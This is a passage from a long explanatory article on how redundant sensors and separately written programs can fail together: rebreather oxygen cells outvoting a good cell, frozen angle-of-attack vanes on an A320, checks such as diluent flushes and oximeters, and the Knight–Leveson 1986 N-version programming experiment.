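During the ascent, the PO2 would drop to a level at which people lose consciousness, although a diver who believed the voted value would expect breathable gas all the way to the surface. This would happen sooner than the table indicates, because the body keeps using oxygen. A working controller might prevent it if the two bad cells still responded to the falling pressure, since the voted value would then drop and the valve would open, but the valve would stay shut if the cells were stuck.

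The decompression calculation would be wrong too. At 30 metres, a diver breathing oxygen at 0.4 bar has 3.6 bar of nitrogen or helium in the loop, but a computer using an oxygen figure of 1.15 bar would calculate for only 2.85 bar. A diver following its schedule would therefore ascend too fast.

Divers have died on ascents like this. *Analysis of recreational closed-circuit rebreather deaths 1998–2010* (Fock, 2013) describes an experienced open-circuit diver who entered the water with his rebreather's electronics switched off. He noticed at about 14 metres, when the PO2 was still a breathable 0.2 atmospheres, and turned back to fix the problem at the surface. He lost consciousness just below the surface and drowned, less than 150 seconds after the dive began. His cells were not at fault, but the ascent would have had the same effect on Pyle.

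Clarke obtained a similar result with a Navy computer model of a dive to 60 feet (18 metres). The oxygen valve fails after 53.7 minutes, and the diver starts to ascend instead of adding oxygen by hand. He loses consciousness at 13.5 feet (4 metres), about nine minutes after the failure.

Pyle identified the correct cell, although *Undercurrent* does not say how. Leon Scamahorn, whose company makes the Megalodon rebreather, pointed out that its users can display each cell's voltage and work out with simple arithmetic that the low cell is right. Michael Menduno, who wrote the *Undercurrent* article, doubted that he would have the presence of mind to do this at 300 feet with an alarm sounding. The computer calculates PO2 from the voltage, so checking the voltage can expose a bad calibration, but a cell that produces the wrong voltage will look plausible on either screen. A more direct check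 is to flush the loop with diluent, whose oxygen content the diver knows.

### Frozen sensors on an Airbus A320

A similar fault contributed to the loss of an Airbus A320 off Perpignan, France, on 27 November 2008, which killed all seven people on board. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, vanes that measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. Its computers used them to prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Three days before the accident, workers rinsed the fuselage without protecting the sensors, and water got into two of them. The water froze during the flight, and both vanes stuck at almost the same angle, 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to findings by the French investigation bureau, the BEA, reproduced in Albright (2016). These angles were normal for cruising flight, and the monitoring system did not warn the crew. When the pilots later slowed the aircraft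 to demonstrate the stall protection, it did not activate. *Hands across the sea*, by the BEA investigators David and Sartorius (2011), attributes this to the two sensors having stopped at identical values. The third sensor still worked and set off the stall warning, but its correct reading did not activate the protection, and the crew lost control. David and Sartorius do not describe how the computers chose between the sensors, so the accident is stronger evidence that two sensors can agree on a wrong value than that they outvoted the third.

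The sensors were not the only cause. The crew had no training for such a check and improvised it at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus's manual specified 14,000. They also missed a clue when the aircraft displayed a message to check its weight. The message appeared because two estimates of the weight, one based on the angle of attack and the other on the take-off weight minus the fuel burned, no longer matched. Comparing two different kinds of measurement had thus revealed a fault that was hidden by the agreement between the two frozen sensors.

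Frozen sensors can also trigger stall protection when it is not needed. An interim report from Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU (2015), describes an Airbus A321 on which this happened in November 2014, after more than one angle-of-attack sensor became blocked. The aircraft lost 4,000 feet, and the crew regained control only after switching off two of the three units that processed the air data. As with the EX-19, the same kind of shared fault could make the system do too little or too much.

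### What the fatality reviews record

Investigators could reconstruct the Perpignan flight because they recovered both flight recorders. Rebreather deaths seldom get such an examination. According to Clarke, the US agency for transport accidents has hundreds of staff and tens of millions of dollars, while the US Navy has at most a handful of diving investigators and no dedicated budget for them. Volunteers who investigate civilian deaths have no legal right to obtain information and no protection from lawsuits.

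The reviews of rebreather deaths have large gaps. *Rebreather Accident Investigations* (Concannon, 2017) reports that DAN collected information on 80 deaths between 1998 and 2006 but could draw few conclusions about their causes. Fock later examined 181 deaths between 1998 and 2010, using a database compiled largely from posts on an internet forum. A group of diving specialists had corrected the errors they knew of in the database.

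Fock found too little information to explain 57 of the 181 deaths. Of the other 124 deaths, 31 were due to hypoxia and 7 to hyperoxia, the two conditions that a failed vote most directly causes. These figures are uncertain because in many cases there was little evidence for the stated cause.

The newest review, *Recreational and technical rebreather fatalities and diving safety status* (Tillmans, Saraiva and colleagues, 2026), covers 241 confirmed deaths between 2013 and 2022. The reviewers could not explain 124 of them. Heart problems played a part in 29 of the remaining 117 deaths, and hypoxia was the likely cause of 21. Tillmans had presented the same counts at a 2023 conference in Malta. The edited proceedings, *Rebreather Forum 4* (Pollock, 2024), give further categories, including hyperoxia, none with more than 14 deaths.

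Hypoxia accounts for 25% of the explained deaths in Fock's review and 18% in the newest review. Lance and colleagues, whose cases run up to 2016, put it at 38.9%. The reviews cover periods that overlap or follow each other closely, so much of the difference probably comes from how the reviewers classified uncertain cases.

None of the counts shows how many deaths involved a faulty cell. Hypoxia can also result from a closed oxygen cylinder, a jammed valve or electronics that the diver forgot to switch on. Fock attributes 80 of the 181 deaths to equipment-related problems, but this category covers the whole rebreather and includes some mistakes in using it. In a separate British set of 27 deaths, 14 involved equipment failure or a unit the diver had not turned on correctly. Tillmans told the Malta conference that the diver's actions, not the equipment, were to blame in most cases DAN had seen.

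The two explanations often overlap. A diver who keeps using cells past their replacement date makes a human error that results in an equipment failure, and a reviewer may classify the death as either. Old age is also a shared cause of cell failure, since a diver who neglects one cell has probably neglected all three.

Some cell failures may leave no evidence. Nigel Jones, a consultant who spoke at Rebreather Forum 3, believes that temporary faults caused many unexplained deaths. A loose connection or a film of water can make a cell read wrongly for a while before it returns to normal. An investigator who tests the cell after it has dried may find nothing wrong.

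Jones also said that three cells are "barely better than one in some circumstances" because they share so many causes of failure. Several rebreather builders told *Undercurrent* that he and Arne Sieber, another speaker, had overstated the problem, given improvements in cell manufacturing, testing and voting software. The reviews cannot settle the disagreement, because Jones has no count of the temporary faults and the builders would need a count of joint failures before and after the improvements. The conference strongly endorsed work on better oxygen measurement.

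Fock's risk calculation repeats the assumption made by the Electrolung's inventors. It gives each cell a 2% chance of failing and squares this to obtain 0.04% for the failure of two. Counting all three pairs raises the figure to about 0.12%, and a beta factor of 0.2 raises it to about 0.48%, twelve times Fock's value. The correction hardly affects Fock's main result, because Fock puts the chance of some critical failure in the whole rebreather at 15.6%, most of it from other parts. All these inputs are assumptions, and Fock notes that there are few or no data on how often rebreathers fail mechanically.

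### The missing dives

A failure rate also requires the number of dives, which nobody records. Fock estimated about 14,000 active rebreather divers in 2010 and 3 to 7 deaths per 100,000 dives, roughly ten times the rate for recreational open-circuit diving. Tillmans and colleagues assume 20,000 active divers and estimate 1.8 to 3.8 deaths per 100,000 dives. In the Malta proceedings, Tillmans warns that the apparent improvement on earlier estimates may not be real.

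These estimates give a rough upper limit on deaths from failed votes, since those cannot outnumber all rebreather deaths. Failed votes themselves could be more common, because a diver may notice that the readings make no sense, switch to the separate gas supply and surface unharmed. Pollock told the conference that when failures end without serious harm, "we will rarely hear of them." Alejandro Garbino, another participant, guessed that there are at least ten near misses for every death.

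Successful votes are just as hard to count. When one cell fails and the other two keep the PO2 at the set-point, there is no accident to investigate, and the diver may just replace the cell. To estimate the beta factor for oxygen cells, an investigator would need a record of every dive on which at least one cell failed and would need to know how often the fault had a shared cause. Accident files over-represent the dives on which the vote failed, so a beta factor calculated from them alone would probably be too high, even though they miss many joint failures.

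US pilots have had a confidential reporting system since 1975, and those who report an incident can expect some leniency from the regulator. DAN accepts reports of diving incidents, but Tillmans told the conference that DAN has nothing comparable to offer divers in return. Andrew Pitkin, a participant, proposed following a representative sample of rebreather divers and recording their near misses as well as their accidents, and Tillmans welcomed the idea. The 2026 review still relies mainly on insurance claims, emergency calls and news reports, which all begin with something going wrong.

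## Bench tests of oxygen cells and of checks that do not rely on a vote

Bench tests show how oxygen cells fail but, like accident files, cannot show how often they fail together. An engineer can put a cell in a gas of known composition, see whether it reads too high or too low, and consider whether the same cause would affect the other two cells. Engineers and physiologists have also tested several checks that can reveal an error even when the cells agree.

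### Faults that raise or lower the reading

If two cells read low, the danger to the diver is too much oxygen, and if two read high, it is too little.

When a cell is running out of lead, its voltage stops rising above a certain PO2, so it reads low above that point. Engineers call this current limiting. *Oxygen sensors and their use within Rebreathers* (Gurr, 2013) reports that a new cell can measure a PO2 of up to about 3.5 atmospheres, but after a year it may reach only 1.5. The diver may not notice, because the cell still calibrates normally in pure oxygen at the surface.

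In *Understanding Oxygen Sensors*, Raymaekers plots the response of a badly worn cell. The cell reads correctly at 1.0 bar, but shows 1.17 when the true PO2 is 1.3 and only 1.28 when it is 3. A controller with a set-point of 1.3 that relied on this cell would never stop adding oxygen. These figures are illustrative, as Raymaekers warns that some of the graphs are for teaching and do not reflect real data.

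Gurr describes how two such cells defeat a vote in stages. In Gurr's example of a voting rule, the controller averages all three cells but drops one that is more than 0.2 from the set-point if the other two are within 0.2 of it. Suppose the set-point is 1.3 and two cells are stuck at 1.15. The average is too low, so the controller adds oxygen, but only the good cell's reading rises. When that reading reaches 1.5, the average is still 1.27. Above 1.5, the controller drops the good cell, averages the two stuck cells to get 1.15, and keeps adding oxygen.

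A coating on the cathode can have the same effect as a lack of lead. *Compact Recreational Rebreather With Innovative Gas Sensing Concept* (Sieber, Schuster and colleagues, 2013) describes a cell with such a coating that calibrated normally at the surface and then failed on a dive.

Other faults make a cell read high. If electrolyte evaporates or leaks from the thin layer between the membrane and the cathode, oxygen reaches the cathode faster and the output rises. A small hole in the membrane also lets in more oxygen, and Raymaekers reports outputs of five or ten times the normal value. Clarke's rule that old cells fail low, never high, holds for cells that have run out of lead, but an old cell can also leak. Heat dries out every cell in a rebreather, so two of them may read high for the same reason. Gurr recommends logging each cell's voltage in air. Ageing lowers the voltage, so an increase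 that temperature or air pressure cannot explain suggests a leak.

Temperature is another influence that may cause much the same error in all three cells, because they warm up in the same gas. Oxygen passes through the membrane about 2–3% faster for each degree Celsius of warming. A temperature-sensitive resistor normally cancels this effect. Without it, a cell calibrated at 20°C would read at least 40% too high at 40°C. Even a working resistor lags when the temperature changes quickly. Gurr gives a worst-case error of 7.5%, which would turn a PO2 of 1.2 into a reading of 1.29 for up to 20 minutes.

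| Fault | Reading | Breathing gas if two cells share the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Little lead left, or a coated cathode | Correct at a low PO2, too low at a high one | Too much oxygen |
| Lost electrolyte, or a hole in the membrane | Too high | Too little oxygen |
| No temperature compensation | Too high if the cell has warmed since calibration, too low if it has cooled | Too little or too much |
| Blocked holes at the back, so that pressure cannot equalise | Too high at depth | Too little oxygen |
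| Loose or broken connection | Zero or unstable | Unpredictable |

### Water on the face of a cell

In Clarke's account of the EX-19, a cell's reading falls when water covers it, but Deep Life, a rebreather developer, says the reading stays at its last value. The physics supports Clarke if the water completely cuts the cell off from the surrounding gas, because a galvanic cell uses up the trapped oxygen and cannot store a reading.

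A rough calculation shows how fast the reading would fall. Suppose the cell gives 10 millivolts in air across a resistance of 150 ohms, which are typical values. At a PO2 of 1.2 bar, it consumes about one billionth of a mole of oxygen per second. A layer of water 1 millimetre thick over 1 square centimetre of membrane holds about 140 billionths of a mole of oxygen at that pressure. At the initial rate, the cell would use up that oxygen in a little over two minutes.

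However, water seldom seals a cell completely. Gurr points out that oxygen still moves through the water to the membrane, but more slowly. The time this takes grows with the square of the water's thickness, from a few seconds for 0.1 mm to several minutes for 1 mm. Sieber, Schuster and colleagues say that a cell normally responds within 6 to 10 seconds, but may need from 30 seconds to several minutes when its membrane is wet.

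Deep Life's description could therefore fit a cell that is responding slowly, or one that water has just covered. The two accounts may describe different stages of wetting or different amounts of water. Measurements under water films of known thickness would show how long a reading can appear frozen. A slow cell reads too high while the PO2 is falling, which may explain the EX-19 accident, and too low while it is rising.

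Condensation is only partly a shared cause, even though all the cells are in the same wet gas. It forms mainly on cold surfaces, and the cells sit in slightly different places, so one may be wet while another is dry.

### What returns and workshop tests can show

Gurr quotes a manufacturer's figures on 10,000 cells used in rebreathers, of which customers returned 0.35%. More than half of the returned cells had flooded, were excessively wet or had no fault the manufacturer could find. Six others had corroded connectors but still worked within specification. The rest, 0.10% of the 10,000, were truly faulty and were roughly 51 to 208 days old.

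This is a low rate for young cells, but Gurr notes that it counts returns rather than failures. A weak cell that a diver throws away after a year is not included. The manufacturer also excluded flooded cells, although a flood is one of the events most likely to damage all three cells together. The figures don't identify which cells were in the same rebreather, so the number of joint failures is unknown.

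Divers can test for current limiting in a pressure pot, a small chamber that exposes a cell to oxygen at more than 1 bar. Sieber (2012) warns in *O2 Sensor Technology for Rebreathers* that a cell may pass this test and still fail on a dive. The pot is at room temperature, but gas leaving the scrubber can heat the cells to 40–45°C. More oxygen then reaches the cathode at the same PO2, so the cell hits its maximum current at a lower PO2.

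Sieber therefore rejects any cell that cannot read at least 2.5 bar in the pot. Even this margin may be small. If the maximum current does not change with temperature and the cell needs 2% more current for each degree of warming, a limit of 2.5 bar at 20°C falls to about 1.5 bar at 45°C. At 3% per degree, it falls to 1.2 bar, below many set-points. Gurr advises against testing cells above 2 atmospheres, so a diver cannot follow both recommendations. Sieber and Gurr both recommend a test with pure oxygen at a depth of 6 metres, where the PO2 is 1.6 bar. Sieber suggests doing this test at the end of the dive, when the cells are warm.

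Sieber also compares the rated life of cells with their actual life. Manufacturers rate a cell by its total oxygen exposure, typically 500,000 to 1,000,000 percent-hours (the percentage of oxygen multiplied by hours). In Sieber's example, a cell used for 100 hours of diving a year accumulates about 412,000 percent-hours in two years, mostly while the rebreather is in storage. Even a cell with the lower rating should therefore last more than two years, but most last only 12 to 18 months.

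This suggests that diving damages cells in ways other than using up their lead. Sieber lists heat, pressure, humidity, carbon dioxide, salt water and knocks during transport. The three cells in a rebreather are exposed to almost all of these together.

### The dispute over independence

Jones made the same point at Rebreather Forum 3 in a talk called "Redundant oxygen sensors: Theory and heresy". According to Undercurrent, Jones gave five reasons why cells are dependent: they may come from the same production batch, they get similar use, share an environment and suffer the same abuse, and the diver checks them with the same measuring equipment and calibration gas. Sieber told the conference that cells may fail independently in a laboratory that keeps to the manufacturer's limits, but that in a rebreather they have a "common history".

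Of these causes, the effect of calibration gas follows from simple arithmetic, and the effects of heat and moisture follow from the way a cell works. The evidence for bad batches is weaker. Raymaekers recalls batches in which more than 95% of the cells lasted two years, others that lasted only a year on average, and some from 2006 and 2007 that started to fail as soon as divers installed them. These are one author's observations, so the figures should not serve as failure rates.

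Jones's remark that three cells may be barely better than one is plausible only if almost all failures are shared. If each cell fails in 5% of cases and the beta factor (the fraction of failures that are shared) is 0.9, a majority vote fails in about 4.5%. Three neglected cells or a flooded rebreather might come close to that level of shared failure, but three new cells in a dry loop probably would not.

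Of the improvements that the rebreather builders cited in reply, better manufacturing should make bad batches rarer, and better testing should remove more worn cells before a dive. Better voting software can handle disagreements between cells more sensibly, but it cannot correct errors on which the cells agree.

Gurr, who also designs rebreathers, suggests that because manufacturing has improved, three cells exposed to the same conditions could all fail within a fairly short time. If all cells of a model last almost equally long, a diver can better predict when to replace them, but three cells of the same age will also wear out at almost the same time. A single cell probably does fail less often now, as the builders claim, but Jones is probably right that the remaining failures are not independent.

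### Replacing cells together or in turn

Replacing cells at different times is one way to make them less alike. Raymaekers simulated a million weekly dives under each of three policies: replacing all the cells every 12 months, replacing a cell only when it failed, and replacing the weakest or oldest cell whenever the newest reached six months.

In Raymaekers's simulation, when a diver replaced all three cells every year, two failed on the same dive about once in 2,000 dives. Replacing cells in turn made this less frequent and used fewer cells. But the cell lifespans were Raymaekers's best guess, and part of the advantage of replacement in turn was built into the simulation. It always drew the lifespans of cells replaced together from a single type of batch, and those of the others from a mixture. This is reasonable if a diver buys three cells at once. The simulation also left out damage from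 a shared history, which Raymaekers acknowledges would make joint failures more common.

Gurr knows of no data showing that staggered replacement makes failure on a dive significantly less likely, and considers the age at which divers discard cells more important. A simple calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose that a cell has a 0.1% chance of giving a wrong reading on a dive in its first six months, 1% in the next six and 3% in the six after that. For cells of a given age, suppose that failures are independent. The average chance that at least two of the three are wrong would then be:

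| Time each cell is in use | All replaced together | Replaced in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.098% | 0.034% |
| 12 months | 0.015% | 0.007% |

Replacing the cells in turn helps because three old cells are never in use together. In this example, discarding every cell at 12 months instead of 18 helps even more, but it uses 50% more cells, and the diver can do both. The failure rates are invented, so only real records could show how large either effect is.

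Even with staggered replacement, two older cells that fail low in the same way can outvote a new cell that is working properly. A diver who assumes that cells of different ages fail independently may trust this vote too much. Staggering also doesn't protect against the wrong calibration gas or a flood, which affect cells of any age.

### The diluent flush

Validation compares a component's output with a known correct value instead of with the output of similar components. In a rebreather, the diluent provides that value. The diver flushes the loop with diluent and compares each cell's reading with the diluent's PO2 at the current depth. If the diluent is air, every cell should read 0.84 bar at 30 metres. A cell that reads 0.6 bar is wrong, even if another cell gives the same reading. The flush is also a remedy, because it leaves the diver breathing a gas of known composition.

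A flush can reveal an error that all three cells share. For example, if the cells had been calibrated with 90% oxygen instead of pure oxygen, they would all show about 0.93 in air at 30 metres, where the correct reading is 0.84.

The main weakness of a diluent flush is that it tests the cells at only one PO2. Two worn cells that cannot read above 1.2 will both still show 0.84 correctly. This explains the advice from Into the Planet for a diver whose cells read 1.6, 1.2 and 1.2. The diver should begin with a diluent flush, but not assume the problem is over if the cells then agree. If the difference returns, the safest choice is to switch to open circuit.

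Gurr suggests testing the cells with diluent at a depth where its PO2 is above the set-point. For air and a set-point of 1.2, that depth is below about 47 metres. This test does not suit every dive, because the rebreather cannot hold its set-point while the diver fills the loop with a richer gas. The oxygen test at 6 metres covers the range above the set-point, but a diver cannot do it at the bottom of a deep dive.

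Wet cells make a flush harder to interpret because they may take several minutes to reach the new value, while breathing gradually lowers the true PO2. The diver must also know the composition of the diluent, remember to compare it with the readings and stay calm enough to do so. Sieber thinks flushing requires too much training and knowledge for recreational divers to do it routinely.

### Automatic validation

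In 2008, Sieber and colleagues built a controller that makes this comparison automatically. Every two minutes, a valve releases diluent directly in front of the cells for five seconds. An opening 0.14 millimetres wide keeps the flow too small to disturb the rest of the loop. The controller converts each cell's reading into a percentage of oxygen, which should be 21% when the diluent is air, and sounds an alarm if the result does not fall below 25%.

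The diluent check detects a cell that has frozen at a high value or is responding too slowly. It would miss some smaller errors, including the error from using the wrong calibration gas, because a cell that reads 11% too high shows 23% and passes. A cell that cannot register a high PO2 also passes, because the check tests only whether the reading can fall. An enhanced version of the controller therefore adds a jet of pure oxygen, which it can use once per dive at 6 to 10 metres.

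The two-minute interval is short enough to give useful protection against hypoxia. In the earlier Mk 16 example, the PO2 falls by about 0.36 atmospheres in two minutes if the oxygen supply stops. A PO2 that started at 1.3 would therefore be about 0.94 at the next check, which is still plenty of oxygen.

Sieber and colleagues published data from a 45-minute dive to 22 metres with two cells. The readings fell during each jet and recovered afterwards, so the mechanism worked under water. The data include no deliberately faulty cells, so they do not show what proportion of faults the mechanism would catch.

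The Poseidon MKVI, a commercial rebreather, uses this type of validation with two cells. Its computer tests them throughout the dive with the diluent and oxygen on board. If each cell can be tested separately, a third is not needed to tell which of two is wrong. The second cell lets the diver continue if the first fails its test.

The extra valves add a shared cause of failure. Sieber, Schuster and colleagues warn that a slightly leaking valve may constantly blow gas over the cells, so that they partly measure the leak instead of the loop gas. Leaking diluent will usually make the cells read too low, and leaking oxygen will make them read too high. A leak in a valve that supplies both cells may make both readings wrong.

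Sieber, Schuster and colleagues tried a cheaper method that needs no extra valves. Their electronics apply a changing voltage to a cell and record the current, which reveals the state of its electrodes and electrolyte. A marked change from the cell's earlier curve indicates that it is close to failing. The cell with the coated cathode had calibrated normally, but its curve was clearly different. This result is encouraging, but it is one example. Because the method examines the cell's chemistry, it would not detect a healthy cell that the diver had calibrated with the wrong gas.

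### Sensors that work differently

Another option is to measure the same gas by a different principle. The 2013 rebreather prototype had an optical sensor beside its two galvanic cells. A blue light makes a dye glow red, and oxygen weakens the glow. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

Signal = signal without oxygen ÷ (1 + K × PO2)

K is a constant that depends on the dye. The sensor contains no lead to run out, humidity hardly affects it, and the diver can replace the dye layer cheaply, even before every dive.

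The formula also shows why optical sensors are less precise at the PO2 that rebreather divers use. If K is 2 per bar, an increase from 0.2 to 0.3 bar changes the signal six times as much as an increase from 1.3 to 1.4 bar. In a pressure chamber, the prototype's readings were accurate to within 2–5% between 0.2 and 1 bar and to within 10% above that, so a reading at 1.3 bar could be wrong by 0.13 bar. The prototype completed dives to 40 metres in the Mediterranean without incident.

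An optical sensor does not age the way galvanic cells do, but it is exposed to the same temperature. Its signal weakens as it warms, which looks like more oxygen, so it needs its own temperature compensation. An uncompensated galvanic cell also reads too high when warm. If the electronics used one temperature measurement to correct both types of sensor, an error in that measurement could push both readings in the same direction. Calibrating both types with the same wrong gas would also cause errors in both.

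If two worn galvanic cells agree and the optical sensor does not, an ordinary majority vote rejects the only good reading. The optical sensor helps only if its disagreement triggers an alarm or a further test, or if the controller gives its reading more weight.

Solid-state sensors use a ceramic that conducts oxygen ions at about 650°C. Sieber, Baumann and colleagues (2011), in *Solid-state electrolyte sensors for rebreather applications*, tested a prototype in a small pressure chamber. It responded in about 0.09 seconds to a sudden change, compared with several seconds for a galvanic cell, and its heat kept moisture from affecting it. Above 1 bar, its output was no longer proportional to the PO2, so it would need calibration at several points. Heating it would drain a typical rechargeable battery in about three hours.

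Helium caused a larger problem. In a mixture with 21% oxygen and 50% helium, the prototype read 0.18 bar instead of 0.21 at surface pressure, and 0.65 instead of 1.05 at 5 bar. Helium conducts heat away from the sensor, and Sieber, Baumann and colleagues think the cooler outer layer lets less oxygen through. If the error at 5 bar were proportional, a controller with a set-point of 1.2 bar would raise the true PO2 to about 1.9 bar. Three of these sensors would all make the same error. Used alongside galvanic cells, they could reveal faults in those cells caused by moisture or worn-out lead, but only if the helium error were corrected.

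### Measuring the diver's blood

A pulse oximeter shines light into the skin and estimates how much of the haemoglobin in the blood is carrying oxygen, so it checks whether the diver is getting enough oxygen without relying on the oxygen cells. The Dewey monitor is named after Dewey Smith, a diver who died of hypoxia. According to Freethink, vibrations from an underwater jackhammer had switched off the computer that controlled the oxygen in Smith's rebreather, a failure that better cells could not have prevented.

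Lance and colleagues first tested the idea at Duke University with ten volunteers on exercise bicycles in a dry pressure chamber. The volunteers breathed from a Mk 16 loop with no oxygen supply, once at surface pressure and once at the equivalent of 23 metres. A forehead oximeter measured their blood oxygen saturation. The researchers assumed that an alarm would sound at 95% and calculated how long saturation would then take to fall to 80%, the start of the range in which people might lose consciousness. They stopped the tests before that point and extrapolated from the trend over the last 15 seconds.

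The average warning time was 41 seconds at the surface and 56 seconds at pressure. The shortest was about 30 seconds. Two of the 20 tests failed because of a measuring instrument, and one of the remaining 18 would have caused a false alarm. A higher alarm threshold might give more warning, but it would also cause more false alarms.

Lance, Natoli and colleagues then tested 28 volunteers in water under four sets of conditions, including cold and warm water. Oximeters on the forehead and the side of the nose gave an average of 32 seconds' warning, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. The average was shorter than in the dry trial but exceeded the researchers' original target of at least 10 seconds, which they considered enough to add gas or switch to another supply. A distracted diver might need longer. The oximeter's position also matters, because cold reduces blood flow to the hands. The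 2017 paper cites work in which this delayed detection at the finger by up to four minutes.

An oximeter can remain independent of the cells' batch, age, moisture and calibration, and of the controller if it has its own electronics and battery, but it detects only hypoxia. *Comparison between Arterial Blood Gases and Oxygen Reserve Index™* explains that blood saturation cannot rise above 100%. The oximeter therefore cannot show that a diver is getting too much oxygen, which is the usual danger when worn cells determine the vote. At a true PO2 of 0.4, blood is already almost saturated, so an oximeter would have warned Pyle only during the ascent, when little time remained.

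Underwater use also brings practical problems. Mulder, Schagatay and Sieber (2021), in *First Evaluation of a Newly Constructed Underwater Pulse Oximeter*, built a waterproof pulse oximeter for freedivers and tested it on dry land, on the fingers of 20 volunteers who breathed air and then a gas with 10.7% oxygen. A later review, *Advances in breath-hold diving research*, reports that movement and slipping sensors still cause false readings and lost data.

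### Which check detects which shared cause

| Shared cause | Diluent flush | Automatic gas jets | Optical sensor beside the cells | Pulse oximeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn cells that cannot show a high PO2 | Only if the diluent's PO2 is high enough | Yes, with oxygen at 6–10 metres | Yes, if the difference is large | No |
| Water on the cells | Yes, but a wet cell needs time to respond | Yes, if the response is too slow | Yes, if the difference is large | Only if it causes hypoxia |
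| Wrong calibration gas | Yes | Only a large error | Not if the diver uses the same gas for both | Only if it causes hypoxia |
| Failed controller | Only with a separate display | No | Only with separate electronics | Only if it causes hypoxia, and with separate electronics |

A dry forehead oximeter and an oxygen test at 6 metres therefore complement each other better than two checks of the same type. The oximeter can warn of hypoxia after the controller fails, and the oxygen test can find cells that would let the PO2 rise too high. Neither continuously checks for too much oxygen at depth, but automatic validation or an independent optical sensor could.

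### Equipment and recommendations

In 2012, when Rebreather Forum 3 endorsed better oxygen measurement, voting among galvanic cells was still the usual design, although Poseidon already used automatic validation. Progress since then has been gradual. At Rebreather Forum 4 in 2023, Gurr still described the future of rebreathers as digital sensors combined with partly automated pre-dive checks and alarms that give the diver instructions. Gurr's paper is in the proceedings edited by Pollock.

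Only one of the 28 recommendations adopted at the 2023 forum deals specifically with oxygen cells (Mitchell and Pollock, 2023, *Rebreather Forum Four consensus statements*). The forum recommended that manufacturers consider adding a warning when the cells are due for replacement, and it discussed warnings based on the time since manufacture. Such a warning addresses the cells' shared age, but not moisture, heat or the wrong calibration gas. The forum also supported research into monitoring the diver's body during a dive, which would include work on oximeters, but it did not recommend any particular device.

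Gurr's advice from 2013 therefore remains relevant to a diver using galvanic cells in 2026. Gurr recommended replacing the cells after 12 to 18 months, testing them occasionally with oxygen at no more than 6 metres, and flushing with diluent when their readings differ. The last rule can miss an error that the cells share, because their readings may still agree. A diver who also flushes when the readings agree has a chance of finding a shared error.

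Better sensors would not prevent most of the deaths in which the diver forgot to switch on the electronics or open a cylinder. DAN reported in 2017 that most people in the industry did not expect optical sensors alone to reduce deaths measurably.

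## Experiments with separately written programs

Joint failures are easier to count in software than on real dives, where the true PO2 is usually unknown. A researcher can run many programs on the same inputs, compare each output with a known correct answer and record every input that two or more programs get wrong, even if no user would notice the errors.

In N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed in the 1970s, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the document that describes what the program must do. All the versions run on the same input, and the majority output counts as correct. Copies of a single program would not help, because each would contain the same mistakes.

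By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310's flap controls ran two separately written programs and disconnected themselves if the programs disagreed. Some advocates hoped voting would also save money by making up for less reliable versions. One suggestion was to buy programs by mail from hobbyists. These savings depended on the versions failing independently.

### The 1986 experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read up to 100 radar points, check 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor.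 The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out shared faults.

Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs, which they considered equivalent to about 20 years of use. Each program returned 241 yes-or-no values. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its values differed from those of a reference program, which had already gone through several million tests.

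Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 700 inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together:

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how many joint failures the individual failure rates would produce by chance:

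P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

For these programs, the probability is about 0.000126, so the expected count in a million inputs is about 126, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed count of 1,255 was 100.5 standard deviations higher. Any result more than 2.33 standard deviations above the expected count would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

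Voting still greatly reduced failures. The published counts imply that an average set of three programs would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, 19 times fewer than a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average set would have failed on about one in a million.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program also failed on all of them.

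### Why the programs failed together

More than one student made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points between the lines to the other two. The angle is 180 degrees if that point lies between the others and zero if it lies at one end. These students checked for only one of the two angles. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

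Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor understanding of geometry rather than an unclear specification. In a questionnaire, the students also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts were hardest. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which some inputs are difficult for everyone. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later found that even different logical errors could make programs fail on the same inputs, because some inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the solution.

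The task itself may cause some of the correlation. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an effect called error masking. In the anti-missile task, a program can misjudge one group of points and still give the right answer if another group meets the same condition. The error shows only on inputs where no other group meets the condition, and these inputs are the same for every program.

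Suppose two programs independently misjudge a group in 1% of cases, but the error is visible on only one input in 50. Each program then fails visibly on 0.02% of inputs, and both fail on 0.0002%. That is 50 times the rate expected if the visible failures were independent, even though the underlying mistakes are independent. Bishop thinks the anti-missile task may be close to the worst case for this effect. But programs also failed together in a later NASA experiment on a navigation task with little scope for masking, so masking cannot be the whole explanation.

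### The criticism and the reply

Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment did not represent proper N-version programming. They said that the students who wrote the programs had followed no prescribed development method, that the programs were short, and that 200 tests were too few. Avizienis believed a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Joseph also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a failed vote whenever most versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed.

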